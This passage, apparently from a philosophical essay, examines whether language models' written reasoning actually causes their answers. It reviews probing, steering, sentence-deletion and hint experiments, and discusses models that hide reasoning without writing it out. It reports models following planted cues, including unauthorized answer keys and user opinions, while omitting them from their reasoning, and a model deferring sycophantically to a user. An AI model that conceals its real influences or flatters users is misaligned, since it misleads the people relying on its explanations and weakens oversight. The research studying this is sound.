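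Cox and colleagues flipped many answers in the same model, Gemma 2 9B, so the difference can't lie in the network. The most likely explanation is that the two studies tried to change different things. The network has to output "yes" or "no", so some of its activations must make one answer more likely than the other. Whether it follows a planted error depends on how everything it writes afterwards relates to that step. The network may have no state that represents "ignore this step", even if researchers can predict that it will ignore the step.

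Jia and Mu's probes may instead have detected something that correlates with the behavior without causing it, such as how hard the question is for the model. Adding a signal that a problem is easy wouldn't give the network the ability to solve it. Cox and colleagues also had the advantage of steering the answer tokens directly.

Steering can fail even when the target is a yes/no answer. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On anachronisms, the probe still had an AUC above 0.9, but steering along its direction had barely more effect than steering along random directions. They suggest that reasoning models' answers depend more on the written text. It's also possible that the probe could read the direction but the model didn't use it, or that the network later corrected for the steering.

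### Concepts shared by direct and reasoned answers

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the activations behind a model's immediate answer to a question with those behind its answer after writing out its reasoning. They used five models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights and kept only cases where the two answers agreed. They then used a separate network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the activations at the answer down into features, which they treated as concepts.

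The two answers usually had many concepts in common. To test whether these concepts mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them from the direct answer and measured how far its probability fell. It usually fell a lot, whereas removing the same number of other active concepts, chosen at random, had almost no effect.

But the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% we would expect if the two were unrelated. We therefore can't conclude that the reasoning and the answer depend heavily on the same concepts just because those concepts are active in both.

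This experiment bears on causal theories, but the candidate for a basis is a state in the activations, not the written text. The model gave the direct answer without writing any reasoning first, so removing concepts while it answers can't show that written reasoning caused anything. At best, it shows that a direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after reasoning, as we would expect if the explanation and the answer had a shared cause. Removing the most active concepts had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared concepts may have mattered mainly because they were strongly active.

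### Friedman and Duede's objection

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to identifying mental states by looking inside a network. They worry mainly that a probe is too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. They use "acceptance" in Michael Bratman's sense, which differs from Lehrer's. Someone who accepts a claim in this sense treats it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A hiker may accept that a bridge is unsafe and take the long way round, though she believes it would hold. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to observe behavior while changing the evidence and the stakes.

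A probe may detect a different concept from the one the researcher intended. If experts widely believe every sentence labeled "true", the probe could be detecting either truth or expert belief.

Both worries apply to the state Cox and colleagues read at the colon. That state might be a belief, a guess, or a representation of the answer the user probably expects. The probe's AUC would be the same in each case, so Friedman and Duede are right that a successful probe doesn't show that a model has a belief.

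Whether the model's "No" expresses a belief or an acceptance matters less for questions about basing than for questions about belief, because an acceptance can also have a basis. If we find that a state representing the divisors of 1,001 led to the "No", we have learned something about why the model gave that answer, even if we can't tell which attitude it expresses.

The experiments also include some of the behavioral evidence that Friedman and Duede want. Giving a model contrary reasoning changes its evidence. Answers about anachronisms often changed in response, while answers about social acceptability mostly didn't, and no probe revealed this difference. Researchers could also vary the stakes, for example by having the user say that a wrong answer would cost her money.

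Behavior alone has limits too, because it can't show which state produced the "No" from the invented Model A and which was only a backup. Friedman and Duede accept that studying a network's internals may produce important results, and deny only that these are the largest part of the explanation. Behavioral and internal evidence seem about equally necessary for establishing basing.

### Tests of commercial models

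Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Jia and Mu tested none with 70 billion or more. The main exception is the work on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, whose weights are public. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) come closest to comparing leading commercial models. They removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed, which required no access to activations.

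On grade-school math, removing a sentence from the written reasoning changed the answer in 4.8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty call the first two models' reasoning "decorative" and o4-mini's "genuine". They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

Either label could be wrong, because the figures would also be low if the sentences overlap or the model can fill in a missing step. The basic counterfactual account fails in the same way for overdetermined beliefs.

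The high figures for o4-mini have a different problem. In a task that involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Basu and Chakraborty also gave the model single sentences from its reasoning. It recovered its original answer in only 1.6% of cases, although guessing would have succeeded about half the time. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer when it received edited reasoning, and the test may have counted each failure as a change.

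*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tests models without altering their reasoning, by comparing their answers to pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers "yes" to both and gives plausible reasons each time, something other than the facts must have influenced at least one answer. The rate of such rationalization was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with written reasoning. A low rate doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answers, since a model that could answer correctly without the reasoning would also be consistent.

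Newer models have replaced all of these and are harder to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. Deleting a sentence from the summary doesn't delete it from the text the model used, and people outside these companies can't read or steer the activations. Until the companies run such experiments themselves or give others access, most evidence about whether written reasoning causes answers will come from smaller or older models.

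## Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can fail to explain its answer by including a reason that didn't cause the answer or by leaving out something that did. Deleting or altering the reasoning can reveal the first kind of failure, but not the second.

Miss Not makes both mistakes if she defends her verdict by citing the fingerprints, which didn't convince her, and doesn't mention that Mansour looks suspicious. But a person can make either mistake without the other. If McCain's wishful thinker cites only her good evidence, she gives a real basis of her belief but leaves out the wish. A juror convinced only by the fingerprints might also cite the eyewitnesses to strengthen her case. She leaves nothing out, but the eyewitnesses didn't influence her verdict.

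An answer can therefore have both a stated and an unstated basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can count a reason as a basis even if it is only one of the belief's causes, so finding a hidden influence doesn't show that the stated reasons had no effect. Suppose a user asks whether 1,021 is prime and adds that a mathematics professor says it isn't. The model writes "1,021 = 7 × 146", which is false because 7 × 146 is 1,022, and answers "No". The professor's opinion may have led the model to write the equation, and the equation may then have led to the answer. In that case, the written reasoning would leave out the professor's opinion, but the equation it includes would still be a cause of the answer.

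### How the hint experiment works

Researchers look for unstated influences by adding one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer from a supposed expert, among other cues, could sway models that never mentioned it in their reasoning. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
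2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases acknowledges the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

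Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Five of the cues were sentences or labels added to the question, and these changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. For the stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. For the looser one, any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", counted as acknowledgment, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

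| Cue | Acknowledged, stricter method | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label on the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

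The two methods differ most on the professor cue. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the stricter judge didn't find that the reasoning relied on him. A model might write that a professor favors B, say that it will check for itself, and then argue for B on other grounds. Such reasoning mentions the cue without giving it as a basis of the answer, so the stricter method is closer to what faithfulness requires.

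By that method, the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the difference may come from more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment or changes to the model. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for measuring how often a model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer.

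By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select one answer, so a short reply would leave out most other considerations too.

Like the basic counterfactual account of basing, the experiment also misses some cases where the cue influences the answer. It counts only cases where the model would have answered differently without the cue, but a cue pointing to B can still help cause the answer when the model would have chosen B anyway. Some of the cases it counts may not be due to what the cue says, because any added sentence might change the answer when the decision is close. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would show how often this happens.

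### Whether a cue is a reason

When a model follows a cue that its written reasoning leaves out, its explanation is incomplete, but its reason for the answer isn't necessarily bad. The cues in these experiments differ greatly in how well they support an answer.

The professor's opinion is testimony, which is how people learn much of what they know. The opinion is wrong in the experiment, but the model can find this out only by working out the answer itself. How much weight the opinion deserves depends partly on how good the model is. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale answered 88.9% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without cues, so it had little reason to defer to an unnamed professor. OLMo-3-7B-Think answered only 49.2% correctly and had much more reason to defer. If OLMo's answer is based on the professor's opinion, it may be doxastically justified, even though the written argument is unfaithful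 because it gives other reasons.

An answer key is even better evidence, if it is genuine. The fact that someone obtained it without permission is a moral reason not to use it, but not a reason to doubt its answers. The cue about the grader is harder to classify because it gives the model two kinds of reason. It is evidence that B is correct, since grading keys are usually correct, but it is also a practical reason to write "B", which would earn the point whether or not B is true. A model that answers for the practical reason may not believe B. If it doesn't, we can still ask what its answer was based on, but there is no belief to evaluate as justified.

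An answer the model supposedly gave earlier is evidence only if the model's judgment was reliable then, and it adds little if the model can work through the question again. A preference for consistency is not evidence that the answer is correct.

The sixth cue in Young's experiment moved the suggested answer to the top of the list without adding any text. This led to a switch in 186 of 5,976 runs. An option's position doesn't normally support it, so position looks like a mere cause here, as in the experiment where people preferred the stockings on the far right. The model could hardly cite position as a reason. At most, it could report that it tends to choose the first option. So asking a model to state everything that influenced its answer asks for more than its reasons.

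### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to acknowledge a cue when, and only when, it changes their answer. They take no position on whether the cue is good evidence, so a trained model may defer to professors as much as before.

In their method, a model answers a question with a cue and again without it. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the reasoning and answer given with the cue and predicts what the first model answered without it. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

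Hase and Potts scored the results by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognized by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly judged uninfluenced, and taking the square root. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero. Training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognized rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. On cues not seen in training, the larger of two Qwen3 models improved from 35% to 70%, and the smaller from 35% to 61%. Merely describing the test to a model also helped, but much less.

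Training helped less when the cue argued *against* an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. The score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking which item is least common instead of most common. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points on these variations, and neither kind of training improved results on the other kind of question.

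In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter and answered that it wasn't wrong. After training, it called the act clearly inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered that it wasn't wrong.

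The training may have taught the model to describe an influence that was already there. But the reasoning comes before the answer, so describing the influence there may also have changed how it works. Before the training, the user's opinion may have led the model to make excuses for her, and afterward to decide openly to agree with her. Either way, the answer is no better supported than before, but the stated reason is now closer to the actual one, and a reader can tell that the answer isn't the model's own judgment.

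Like the hint experiment, the method can miss a basis that the answer didn't need. Suppose a model works out that B is correct and also relies on a professor who says so, and either alone would have been enough. Removing the professor doesn't change the answer, so the simulator will predict it correctly even if the reasoning never mentions him. The reasoning then counts as faithful although it leaves out one of the answer's two bases.

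### Computation that leaves no text

In all these experiments, the models wrote reasoning that could have mentioned the cue. But a model can also solve a problem without writing any steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when its written reasoning is switched off. These include tasks where it must answer immediately with a number, so it can't work through the steps in its reply instead.

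The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition math problems without written reasoning, rating the problems by how long they take people to solve. Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found a similar figure for Astra, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

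This doesn't make written reasoning unnecessary. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps, but that it still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has begun to use *recurrent depth*, in which a network runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Like adding layers, this allows more computational steps, each depending on the one before, between one token and the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that models' written reasoning could become harder to follow, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture.

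OpenAI also ran tests similar to the hint experiment. Some used health questions with a patient's opinion as the cue. The cue changed how often Astra gave each answer, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers acknowledged the cue more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning could miss an influence that the final answer discloses.

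We may be able to detect an influence of this kind only across many samples. Suppose a cue raises the probability of answer B from 0.4 to 0.6. In 100 samples, we would expect B about 60 times instead of 40, but we couldn't pick out 20 of those answers as the ones the cue produced, because it may have contributed to all 60.

On causal theories, a basis doesn't in principle have to appear as text. If Astra silently factors 1,001 and answers "No" because of the divisors, its answer is as well based as if it had written the equation. People seldom write out their reasons either. Theories that require a meta-belief can allow the meta-belief to be unwritten too, since a thinker can take a divisor to show that a number isn't prime without saying so.

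When a model could solve a problem only by writing out the steps, a correct answer was evidence that the steps had mattered. As models need fewer written steps, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of this, and a reason's absence from the text becomes weaker evidence that the answer wasn't based on it. A model that writes no reasoning leaves out every reason that affected its answer, though it also can't list one that had no effect. Researchers then have to look for the reasons that mattered by changing the question or studying the model's activations.

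### Whether a model's answers can be debased

Schaffer's debasing demon leaves a person's good evidence in place but makes her beliefs rest on a blind guess. Hints that point to the right answer come closer to this case than the misleading hints used in most experiments. Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers (2025), whose results Young reports, gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If a helpful hint produced the answer and the model then wrote a valid proof that contributed nothing to it, the text would contain a true answer and good reasons, but the answer would not be based on those reasons. The hint might still be a respectable basis, as testimony often is, so an answer based on something like the option's position in the list would be closer to the demon case.

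Bondy and Carter argue that such a demon is impossible, because the evidence would sustain the belief if the guess were absent, and they think that is enough for basing. The demon is also impossible if a meta-belief is enough for basing, as Tolliver holds, because the victim believes the evidence is a good reason.

We readily assume that a person's good evidence would sustain the belief if the guess were gone, but this needs checking in a network. The results differ between the two invented models that answer "No" about 1,001. Without the digit cue, the factorization keeps Model A's answer at "No", so Bondy and Carter's argument applies and the cue can't debase the answer. In Model B, the factorization has almost no effect even without the cue. Unless something else is blocking the factorization, it isn't a basis of Model B's answer even by Bondy and Carter's standard.

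They could reply that Model B doesn't really have the factorization as a reason if it can't use it. That would be fair if the factorization never affected anything the model did. But the same state might let Model B list the divisors of 1,001 correctly or explain to a pupil why the number isn't prime. Model B would then have a reason it can use, and only the route from that reason to this answer would be missing. A debased model is therefore possible, since nothing in how networks learn seems to prevent this division, though perhaps no human mind could be divided in this way.

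Bondy and Carter's argument changes what we call the basis of Model A's answer, but not how far a user can trust its next answer. If the user asks about 1,021, which is prime, Model A will have the digit cue but no factorization, and the cue alone is enough to make it answer "No".
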